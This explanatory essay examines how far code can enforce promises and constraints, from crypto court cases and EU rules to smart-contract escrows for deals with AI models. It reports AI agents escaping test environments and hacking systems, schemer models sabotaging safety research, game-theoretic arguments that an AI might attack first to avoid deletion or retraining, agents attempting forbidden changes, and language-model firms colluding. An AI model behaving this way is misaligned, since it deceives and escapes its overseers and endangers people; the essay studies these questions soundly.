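Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold by computer. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, which left the market nearly empty. Quoine's system then wrongly classified some customers' loans as unsafe and bought ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers left came from B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a normal price of about 0.04, for when there was too little market data.

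B2C2 sold about 309 ether this way and received

309 × 10 = 3,090 bitcoin

instead of roughly 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about an essential term. But both sides had traded by program, and because a program can't know anything, most of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the program. The programmer had not foreseen this failure or set the fallback price to exploit one, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. B2C2 was entitled to damages, but not to the bitcoin itself.

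One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and had little doubt that such a trader would have recognised a serious error. Under his approach, nobody can profit from an absurd result merely because no human was watching. The majority's approach makes automated trades more predictable, because a judge can't later decide that a price was too good.

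The decision gives a code-enforced result some legal protection, since an operator that promises results are final and then reverses one may have to pay damages. But that protection came from Quoine's written terms and a court's judgment, not from the program, which Quoine had overridden within a day.

The majority's test would be hard to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's programmer chose the number 10 and the program used it as instructed, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the price a language model will offer for a hotel room. The trial judge in the Quoine case had already noted that the law might have to develop differently for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

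### Tornado Cash

The best evidence that code can escape the law comes from Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hide where money came from. Users deposit a standard amount of ether and later withdraw it to a new account by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, in a procedure with more than a thousand participants. After that, nobody could alter those contracts, switch them off or exclude a user.

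In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, mainly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. Six users sued, including some who had wanted privacy for ordinary reasons such as donating to Ukraine.

They won in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that owning something includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the unalterable contracts, so nobody owned them and they weren't property. The court acknowledged that this left a gap that criminals could use, but said that Congress would have to close it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

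A government with some of the strongest financial powers in the world failed to stop a program for more than two years, then lost in court because the program had no owner. It would probably have won if the developers had kept an admin key. The ruling gives designers a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to make a contract unalterable.

The sanctions still considerably affected the people and companies around the contracts. Circle froze the USDC held in the contracts, and a website that hosted the code temporarily removed it. For several months, most new Ethereum blocks came through MEV-Boost services that left out transactions involving the sanctioned accounts. Other validators still added these transactions to the ledger, but often after a delay.

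Prosecutors also charged the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. DL News reports that Storm then asked the judge for an acquittal, with a hearing due in April 2026. The developers had given up their keys and so could not obey an order to stop the program, but they could still face punishment for having built and promoted it.

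The cases suggest that courts can often act against people, keys, exchanges and developers when they can't act against the code. But the thieves who robbed Bybit are probably in North Korea, where no American or Singaporean judge can reach them. Cases that end in court also tend to have an identifiable defendant, so court records make the law look more effective than it is.

A constraint on an AI would rarely be as hard for courts to reach as Tornado Cash, which needs no outside facts and handles a currency that exists only on its own ledger. An AI runs on physical computers that somebody owns, and a court can order the owner to switch them off, even if the constraint's rules are in a smart contract that nobody can alter.

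### Who decides on the exception

If people can nearly always intervene somewhere, it matters who has the final say. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) answers that question using an old dispute between the legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt.

Kelsen wanted a legal system in which no one is subject to another person's will. In his theory, a rule is valid if someone made it according to a higher valid rule, even if it is unjust. The chain of rules ends in a *basic norm*, which people have to presuppose because nothing in the system can justify it. Blockchain validators similarly check whether a transaction follows the network's rules, not whether it is fair, and everyone presupposes that these rules should be followed.

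Schmitt objected that rules only work in normal conditions. In a war or a financial collapse, someone has to decide that conditions are no longer normal and what to do about it, and the existing rules don't settle either question. Schmitt held that whoever decides on this exception is the real sovereign, however impersonal the system looked before. He later supported the Nazis, and Reijers and colleagues stress that they use his criticism as a challenge without endorsing it.

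Reijers and colleagues find that The DAO fits the pattern of a constitutional emergency well. The attack upset the normal order, no procedure in the code could return the money, the developers in effect declared an emergency in their private chat, and the hard fork created a new order. But constitutions often specify who can declare an emergency, what powers they gain and how long it lasts. Ethereum had no such rules, and no president or judge. Reijers and colleagues worry that the decision will then fall to the private groups with the most money and influence, and that these groups will have no shared idea of the common good to guide them, because the system distinguishes only between valid and invalid transactions.

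Schmitt's argument explains why a constraint can't consist only of code, since somebody must handle what the code did not foresee. It works less well as a general theory. Nobody declared an exception for the Parity wallets, and the money is still locked. A follower of Schmitt could reply that Ethereum's users decided there was no emergency, but then every outcome would confirm the theory. Schmitt's sovereign also rules over everyone, whereas the opponents of the 2016 fork kept their own ledger. In the Quoine case, the operator decided on the exception, but a court later held it liable for doing so. Where an identifiable company is involved, a court is therefore more likely to have the final authority than whoever controls the software.

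Preston Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law* compares the owner of a server to a barbecue host who has a trespasser removed, and Byrne considers neither a lawgiver. Smart contracts differ because a court may find it too expensive or difficult to enforce an order against them without getting hold of the users and their keys. Judges have to take this into account, as they already do with local customs and moral views, so Byrne considers code one source of law, though still subject to it.

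In 2023, Byrne cited the example of a French court that had just excused the people behind an attack on Platypus Finance, another lending application, while American prosecutors were treating similar conduct at Mango as a serious crime. The later American acquittals support Byrne's view. Both judges considered what the software did and the lack of other rules, but decided for themselves how much that mattered.

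### Laws that require a stop function

Legislators can also forbid certain unstoppable programs in advance. Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, most of which took effect in September 2025, does this for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Whoever sells or deploys one must make sure it can be stopped or interrupted. The contract must also resist tampering, control access, and preserve its records if someone shuts it down.

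A contract like those of Tornado Cash could not meet this requirement. But the article covers only data sharing, so it does not apply to the escrow for the machine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the article as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital rules, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before it is repealed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places a broader duty on developers of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. They must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse a result, and can safely halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for most such systems, and until August 2028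 for AI built into products such as machinery.

A stop function conflicts less with code-enforced limits than it may seem to. The key to the family's gate could let its holder block every payment but not raise the cap or send money anywhere. Someone who stole that key could ruin the holiday but could not spend the budget. The stop function in the library behind the Parity wallets was worse because its effect was permanent. The conflict is more serious for a program that is supposed to keep an AI running or keep paying for something.

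### Outside checks on AI companies

The AI Act also gives the Commission powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use them. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be

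0.03 × 20 billion = 600 million euros

The first major use of these powers may concern constraints that failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. By October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

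The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, the Commission has little power over containment during testing, when developers know least about what a new model can do.

In the United States the checks are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment follows from an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start before they know what to measure.

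An auditor with access to a company's records could still discover that an employee had quietly loosened a limit, but that depends on how much the company must disclose. A company that breaks a voluntary promise also faces no fine like the Commission's.

### A government that wanted fewer limits

Governments sometimes want looser limits. In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. The department later wanted the freedom to do both, and in early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its models.

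Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the contract and to declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label the government normally uses for companies with links to foreign adversaries. They also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The department argued that it already had to obey the law and that a supplier should not be able to veto a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

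Anthropic refused to remove the two limits. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar restrictions. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

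The two limits were mainly terms in a contract, so the dispute did not test enforcement by code. But a company could try to protect such limits by building them in a way it can't undo, so that it can truthfully tell the government it is unable to comply. The developers of Tornado Cash were in that position with their program. An AI company would find it much harder to reach that position, because it can train another model without the limit, and a government that can direct its production could order it to. The government can also buy from a competitor. Anthropic kept its two limits in February because its managers were willing to lose the contract.

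## Protecting an AI's interests by code

Suppose an AI company suspects that one of its models is secretly working against it, for example by knowingly writing weak safety tests. The company could offer the model a reward for confessing, such as money for a cause it favours. The model would have little reason to believe the offer, because it can't sign a contract or sue, and the company owns it and could retrain or delete it after a confession. Some researchers are therefore looking for promises that a company could not break, and a program that holds money and pays it out automatically is an obvious candidate.

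### What a promise could buy

*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that offering deals to schemers could make AI safer. A *schemer* is an AI that pursues goals its developers don't want while behaving well enough to escape notice. Early schemers are those with less than a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control over the future. A newer model that may have quite different goals will soon replace an early schemer, so the schemer could gain more from even a modest offer than from continued sabotage. In return, it could stop spoiling safety research, report the security holes it has found, or show its developers how it deceives them. The developers would then know about the problem before they released a more dangerous successor.

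The argument requires an AI that has goals, compares its options and wants something people can reasonably provide. The AI does not have to be conscious. An AI that expects to win by force would probably ignore the offer.

### Why a right to stay switched on may not help

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) goes further and proposes that the law let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. At present an AI belongs to its developer, who may alter or delete it, and the state would side with the developer if the AI resisted. An AI that pursues its own goals uses up the developer's resources, so the developer has a reason to replace it, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

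They model the situation as a game. In each cell below, the first number is what AIs get and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

"Attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting or retraining an AI counts. If people attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If people leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The same is true for people, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change the result, because an AI that already expects deletion has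 nothing more to lose.

One possible remedy is a legal right not to be switched off or deleted needlessly. The owner could still make the AI work for them all day, but a penalty would discourage the worst treatment. With this right, an AI in the model that obeys an exploitative owner gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and the owner gets 3,500 instead of 5,000. Neither side attacks, because the AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the owner gets more by exploiting the AI than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

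This peace depends heavily on the payoffs. *V* is the prize for a one-sided attack, and *t* is the amount that the right transfers to the AI. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000, and the owner prefers this arrangement only if *V* − *t* is more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met only if *V* is more than 4,000. If the prize is 3,999, no version of the right works, although the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

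Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would trust people to uphold the right. Whatever the right gives AIs, it takes from people, so people are more tempted to abolish it the more it protects AIs. If AIs are becoming stronger every year, people also have a reason to act while they still can. An AI that expects people to withdraw the right faces the situation in the first table again, where it does better by attacking.

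### Why trade might

Contracts could work better because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time, and a court could enforce that deal. A mutual promise not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take the computer time back, and the right to sue, so that nobody could extort it by threatening to destroy it.

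In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. An attack gives the attacker at most 5,000 and ends all trade, so peaceful trade becomes more profitable than attacking after 1,667 trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that people usually value later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the effect is tiny. If each side values every trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only

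3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. The reduction has to be below 0.06 percent per trade for peace to pay. Thousands of trades a day might achieve that, but an AI that expects a newer model to make it obsolete within months might not value the future enough.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AIs became better at everything, because an AI might leave some work to people and spend its own time on something more valuable. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these people could hurt one another to a roughly comparable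 degree and lived under laws made by people, so it is hard to know how much of this evidence would apply to an AI.

### Smart contracts as unbreakable promises

If AIs became rich through trade, legislators might be tempted to confiscate their wealth. One forum contributor replied to this worry that blockchains can make property hard to confiscate. Someone on another forum suggested that a company could put its promises to an AI into smart contracts, so that it would be physically unable to break them and even a hostile AI could rely on them. The same person wanted researchers to extend such contracts to as much of the real world as possible, including computing power, but acknowledged that it is hard to get accurate information into them.

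AIs can already hold property in this way without a legal right to it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a 2024 payment between two AI agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets, and another agent that reportedly became a millionaire through a joke currency called GOAT. The paper treats this as a danger and calls for research on preventing harm by such agents. Code that stops people from taking a well-behaved AI's money would protect an AI that uses its money to hire criminals just as well.

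*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written by Leskelä for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, compares ways AI systems might make binding commitments to one another. A useful method should cover many kinds of promise, work with many designs of AI, and take up resources worth less than the cooperation. One advantage of automatic devices, such as self-enforcing programs, is that an outsider can often see exactly what a simple one will do. But they handle unexpected events badly and probably can't express most of the agreements that matter. The party that sets up a device may also have arranged a way to cheat despite it.

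The analysis hardly discusses promises between people and AIs, but these problems seem to apply to them too. For example, a company could lock a million dollars in a contract for its model and then delete the model.

Leskelä also notes that simple devices work better for destructive threats than for complicated trades. A program that publishes stolen files unless a ransom arrives only has to check for a payment, whereas one that rewards honest research needs somebody to judge honesty. Better tools for making promises binding could therefore help blackmailers more than they help AIs and people cooperate. Leskelä also thinks a long record of honest small deals proves little, because a party that planned to cheat would wait until the stakes were high. The same objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's 1,667 trades.

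### Promises that go through other people

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that uses ordinary courts and came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AI names several people it trusts, preferably in different countries, and the company signs a separate contract with each of them. Each person takes on an obligation to publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, which helps make the contract valid. The company agrees to pay them if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.

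If the company refuses to pay, the people it signed with can sue it, and the court can treat the case as an ordinary dispute between a person and a company without deciding whether an AI has rights. But no law enforces the last promise. Instead of trusting the company, the AI has to trust the people it chose, and a dishonest one could win the case and keep the money.

In Redwood Research's version, a foundation's trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of the money stays in escrow until people can reliably judge the AI's behaviour. Nardo now thinks the credibility would come mostly from particular people who keep their promises, and less from any "legal or cryptographic mechanism".

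A commenter on Nardo's post suggested combining the two approaches. The company would put the money into a smart contract with a fixed recipient, and the trusted people would only signal whether to pay it out or return it, so they could not keep it for themselves. But the company would have to hand over the money at the start, which may discourage it from making the promise.

Another commenter, Stephen Fowler, objected to the whole idea. If prominent researchers felt bound by promises to an AI, a manipulative AI would have a new way to influence society, and the AIs that people felt they owed the most might be the most persuasive ones. A fixed sum limits this danger somewhat, because the AI can't talk anyone into increasing it, but it could still persuade the judges.

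### An escrow from 2026 to 2030

Suppose a company deposits ether worth a million dollars in an Ethereum contract with no admin key in December 2026. Its model is supposed to help with safety research, and not sabotage it, until the end of 2029. In January 2030, five judges vote. Three votes in favour send the money to a recipient named in the code, and three against return it to the company.

The AI first has to believe that the contract exists. Everything it reads comes through computers that the company controls, so the company could show it a fake ledger. A cryptographic proof wouldn't solve this, because the company's computers would also run the check. Nardo accepts that this is a serious problem with no clever solution, but expects it to be smaller for an AI that moves freely around the internet, because the company would have to fake much more. That freedom would also make the AI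 harder to supervise.

If the model does believe in the contract, six more things have to go right.

| What has to go right | Can code secure it? |
|---|---|
| The company leaves the deposit alone | Yes, if the program has no bugs |
| The judges decide honestly | No |
| The money goes where the AI wanted | Only as far as the named account |
| The model still exists in 2030 | No |
| Nobody outside the deal intervenes | Partly |
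| The money buys something the AI wants | No |

The program can count the judges' votes but can't check whether they are right. The judges would need records of what the model did for three years, and the company keeps those records. It could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records on the ledger, which would reveal any later change, but the code couldn't stop it from deleting them. Redwood Research points out one advantage of waiting until 2030, which is that people may by then have much better tools for finding out what an old model was trying to do. The contract also needs a rule for where the money goes if there is no verdict. If it goes back to the company, the company gains by persuading three judges not to vote, and if it goes to the AI's recipient, an AI that has behaved badly gains when they don't vote.

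A model running on a company's computers has no private place to keep an account's secret key, because the company can read the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. The recipient therefore has to be someone else, such as a charity or one of the people in Nardo's scheme. The code can guarantee that the money reaches that account, but not what happens to it afterwards. If Ethereum replaces its signatures before 2030, the recipient also has to switch to a new key in time.

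By 2030 the model will be several generations old. A contract could pay a yearly fee to anyone who proved, by a cryptographic test, that they still had its parameters. But the company could decide that the fee wasn't worth it and delete them, and stored parameters do nothing until somebody runs the model. Whether the model is kept or run doesn't matter if the AI only wanted a donation to an animal charity.

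It is also unclear which AI made the deal. A model may not remember the negotiation in its next conversation, and when Nardo published the scheme, no AI had aims that lasted from one year to the next. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal or putting a summary into every prompt, but either way the model learns about the promise from the company that made it.

A fork of Ethereum over a million dollars is very unlikely, and ether has no issuer that could freeze the deposit. But a court could order the recipient to hand over the money, or a legislature could forbid payments on behalf of AIs. The recipient would then have to choose between the AI's wishes and the law.

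An AI might want to get computing time, donate to a cause, or keep its goals unchanged. Money can pay for the first two if ether still has value and someone is willing to sell to the AI or its representative. But the company that holds the AI's parameters decides whether anyone changes the AI's goals.

Some arithmetic shows how much the code contributes. Suppose the AI thinks each of the six things is 90 percent likely, independently of the others. The chance that all of them go right is

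0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

so the promise of a million dollars is worth about 530,000 to it. If code makes the first one certain, the chance rises to 0.59 and the value to about 590,000, a modest gain. But if the AI gives the company only a 20 percent chance of leaving the deposit alone, the promise is worth about 118,000 without the code and 590,000 with it. A smart contract therefore helps most when the AI distrusts the company much more than it distrusts the judges and everyone else involved.

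The company could also make up for doubts by offering more money. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer would itself look suspicious.

### Protections for a model in use

No smart contract could make people keep running a model or treat it kindly. Kindness is especially hard to put into code, because the same words can be abuse in one conversation and part of a novel in another. A program that enforced kindness would need someone or something to judge every exchange, and it would have to run on the company's own computers.

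The existing protections are therefore company policies. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules for users have prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Users may still swear at Claude when it breaks their program, write dark fiction with it, or test it for research.

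Anthropic enforces its ban on sustained, needless abuse of its models with a function that lets a model end a conversation. It first gave this function to two Claude models in August 2025. A model is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after it has refused and tried to change the subject several times, and never when the user seems to be at risk of harming themselves or others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the function works in Anthropic's chat application and its programming tool. Anthropic has not published how often models use it.

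This is partly enforcement by code, since the software closes the conversation without staff approval. But the model decides when to use the function, and Anthropic can remove it at any time. The ban also applies to users and exempts research, so it does not restrict what Anthropic does to its own models.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. This covers storage, which a smart contract can't guarantee. The promise depends on Anthropic keeping its word and surviving, and no AI could sue if the company broke it.

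### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks companies should not offer such protections. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AIs are "internally hollow" and do not feel or suffer. He mainly criticizes the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution and uses in training. It tells Claude that the company is unsure whether Claude is a *moral patient*, meaning something whose interests matter for its own sake. Suleyman argues that a model trained this way will act as if it were entitled to freedom and rights, and that people may then be unable to control it. He also said Microsoft would not adopt comparable protections, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

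Suleyman's certainty that AIs feel nothing goes beyond the evidence. Salib and Goldstein describe some scientific theories that tie consciousness to how information flows through a mind, which might allow it in a computer, and others that tie it to a biological brain or a body. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, or whether it must also be able to feel pleasure and pain. Goa reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15 percent in 2025, and that a later Claude model's estimate for itself was 15 to 20 percent. The model's estimate is weak evidence because training shapes a model's statements about itself.

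The argument about control is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if AIs had no experiences. Salib and Goldstein also set consciousness aside, but they conclude nearly the opposite, that an AI with something to lose has a reason to cooperate. Both arguments may be partly right. Telling a model that it may deserve rights could make it more demanding, while paying it for a specific service might not. Redwood Research proposes experiments in which researchers offer deals to models that deliberately hide their abilities, and then honor those deals.

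Until there is better evidence, it matters how easily people can undo a protection. Anthropic can withdraw its ban if models misuse it, and the 2030 escrow can lose at most a million dollars. A program that prevented anyone from switching off a model would be far riskier, because it would protect a dangerous model as well as a harmless one.

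## Combining code with people who can step in

A wrong constraint is dangerous if nobody can undo it, but letting anybody undo constraints would make them nearly useless. Many designers therefore let code handle ordinary cases and give certain people limited powers over the rest. How much those people need to do depends on how well the code works without them, which recent experiments have begun to measure.

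### An airline's agent, with and without gates

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on an AI customer service agent for a simulated airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by another AI, and can change bookings in a database. The airline's written policy forbids some changes, such as cancelling certain tickets, but the booking software carries out any correctly formatted request. In 78 percent of the failed runs, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

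The researchers added four gates, short programs that looked up the booking and blocked forbidden changes. They ran each of 50 tasks five times, mainly with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024.

| Share of runs that succeeded | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks where a gate refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, other tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
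| GPT-5.2, all tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |

With GPT-4o mini, the gates blocked 132 requests in 83 of the 250 runs. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate blocked something, and the gain was almost the same when the experiment was repeated with three times as many runs. The agent also solved tasks more consistently. The share it solved in all five attempts rose from 8 percent without gates to 26 percent with them.

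In one task, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, but at most once in 16 without them. The gate checked the database, so the false time had no effect.

The gates also made mistakes. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. In a larger set of five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, but removing any one of the other four raised it by three to six points, even though one of them had never refused a valid request. Some of this may be chance, but a correct refusal can still leave the agent stuck. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

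Gates made no clear difference in a simulated shop whose software already checked the rules. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether emphasising the rules in the prompt would have worked just as well. Both models are old, and newer ones may break the policy less often. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs, so better models don't immediately remove the need for gates.

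If one of these gates crashed, the system let the agent's request through. This avoids annoying customers, but a gate that guards something dangerous should refuse every request when it fails.

### A written ban and an enforced fine

A gate works best when a single request breaks the rule. Two companies can divide a market through a series of decisions, each of which may look normal. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two firms run by language models. In every round, each firm chose how much to make of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could avoid competing by each specialising in a different product.

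The researchers ran each of three arrangements 90 times. Without rules, the firms colluded severely in 50 percent of the runs. A written ban in their prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. In the third arrangement, a program monitored the published market results and could warn, then fine, then suspend a firm. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent, or five runs in 90.

The idea is to make collusion unprofitable. If *p* is the chance that the program detects collusion and penalises it, *S* the cost of the penalty and *G* the extra profit from colluding, then the penalty should deter a firm when

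*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and the program catches it 40 percent of the time, the penalty must cost at least 250.

The firms under this program also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties. The written ban never changed, but these reminders may have caused part of the improvement. Fines also work only on an agent that acts to protect its balance. Someone who has hijacked the family's travel agent doesn't mind if the family loses a deposit, so a gate still protects better against a single large payment.

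### Escape hatches

Somebody should be able to correct the airline's baggage gate, which was wrong about 95 percent of the time. But a person who can switch off that gate can probably switch off the cancellation gate too. That gives an attacker a reason to steal the person's password, and a manager a reason to use it to please an important customer. If nobody can override the code, mistakes become permanent, as happened with the Parity wallets.

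The theft from The DAO prompted several proposals for letting people intervene in smart contracts. Five days after the theft, the lawyer and computer scientist Bill Marino argued in *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) that programmers should copy contract law, which has let people undo bad deals since Roman times, when buyers returned rotten fruit. A smart contract could include a switch that disables a faulty function, or keep each function in a separate program that people can replace. It could also hold payments in quarantine, so that cancelling the contract would automatically return everyone's share.

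Marino suggested that the power to cancel should belong either to all the parties acting unanimously or to a trusted authority. Unanimity would not have helped The DAO, because the attacker was one of the parties. A trusted authority could have acted, but anyone who can replace a function can also replace it with one that steals the money.

Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs* (2016) appeared a few weeks later and rejected keyholders altogether, because they might act for their own gain, be threatened, or have their keys stolen. People were also reluctant to hold the keys, because a court might find them liable for failing to stop a contract that broke the law.

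The alternative was to delay every payment, for example by 24 hours. During the delay, an automatic check or a vote of the participants could cancel the payment, and a record of earlier steps would show where to return the money. An automatic check that the ether paid out matched the tokens cashed in would have stopped the attack on The DAO. But such a check, like a tool model, can miss the same problems that the contract misses.

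The vote was meant to catch problems the check missed. The post suggested that 53 percent of The DAO's participants might have to agree, which seems unlikely within 24 hours. When Arbitrum token holders voted this autumn on returning money to Binance, they reached the required turnout only two days before voting was due to close.

### Waiting periods and expiry dates

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake, even a kind they didn't foresee. It can also protect people from those in charge. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires an eight-day wait after token holders approve a change to the network's software, followed by further delays, so that anyone who objects can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

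However, a delay also makes every honest user wait, and it achieves nothing if nobody is watching. It also prevents quick repairs, so designers usually let somebody skip it in an emergency, which brings back some of the danger. The program that enforces the delay can have bugs too. In another *Security Council Emergency Action* notice, from May 2026, Arbitrum reported a vulnerability in the contract that enforces some of its waiting periods.

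An expiry date helps when a contract gets stuck. With the kind that Buterin proposed, which leaves an owner in control, the money is permanently lost only if the contract fails and the owner is also missing or dishonest. If the chance of the contract failing is 5 percent and the chance of a bad owner is 10 percent, independently of each other, the chance of a permanent loss is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

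or one in 200. But a dishonest owner can now take money from a contract that worked perfectly, so the method suits temporary contracts that should be nearly empty by the expiry date.

People can also put an expiry date on the override. Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names, has a council that can cancel malicious proposals. ENS explains that anyone could permanently disable this power two years after the council's contract began. As that date approached in July 2026, the original danger remained because the treasury was still large compared with the number of active voters. The Defiant's *ENS DAO votes to seat new security council weeks after founder blocked* reports that the founder had blocked a renewal weeks earlier. The members argued over who should hold the veto before they appointed a new council to serve until July 2028.

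The expiry date forced the members to reconsider the council's power, which they might otherwise have left in place out of habit. It could also have removed their protection in the middle of a dispute. A renewal proposal on the voting site Tally included a function for extending the council's term. Only a vote of the members can trigger it, so the council can't extend its own power.

### Caps on loss

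A cap limits the damage from mistakes nobody has thought of, which makes it one of the most useful rules for an AI agent. It also makes an attack less worthwhile, as Szabo's standard requires. The DAO had no cap and collected a seventh of all ether.

A spending cap may occasionally block someone who has a good reason to spend more, and each exception weakens the cap. An agent with several accounts may also have a separate cap on each, so the owner has to limit the total. Caps do little to prevent harm that doesn't grow with the amount, since a single leaked file may be enough to cause it.

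### A pause without a power to seize

The ENS council shows how narrow an override can be. Any four of its eight members can cancel a proposal, but they can't make or change one, or move money. Someone who stole four of their keys could block the organisation's decisions but not empty its treasury. The thief could presumably also block a decision to abolish the council, which is another reason for the expiry date.

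Arbitrum's Security Council has much broader powers. In an emergency, nine of its twelve members can install any software. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze 30,766 ether after the Kelp theft. It added a function that let it act as the thief's account, moved the ether to an address where only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, and then removed the function. The ether was worth about $71 million, out of $292 million stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*.

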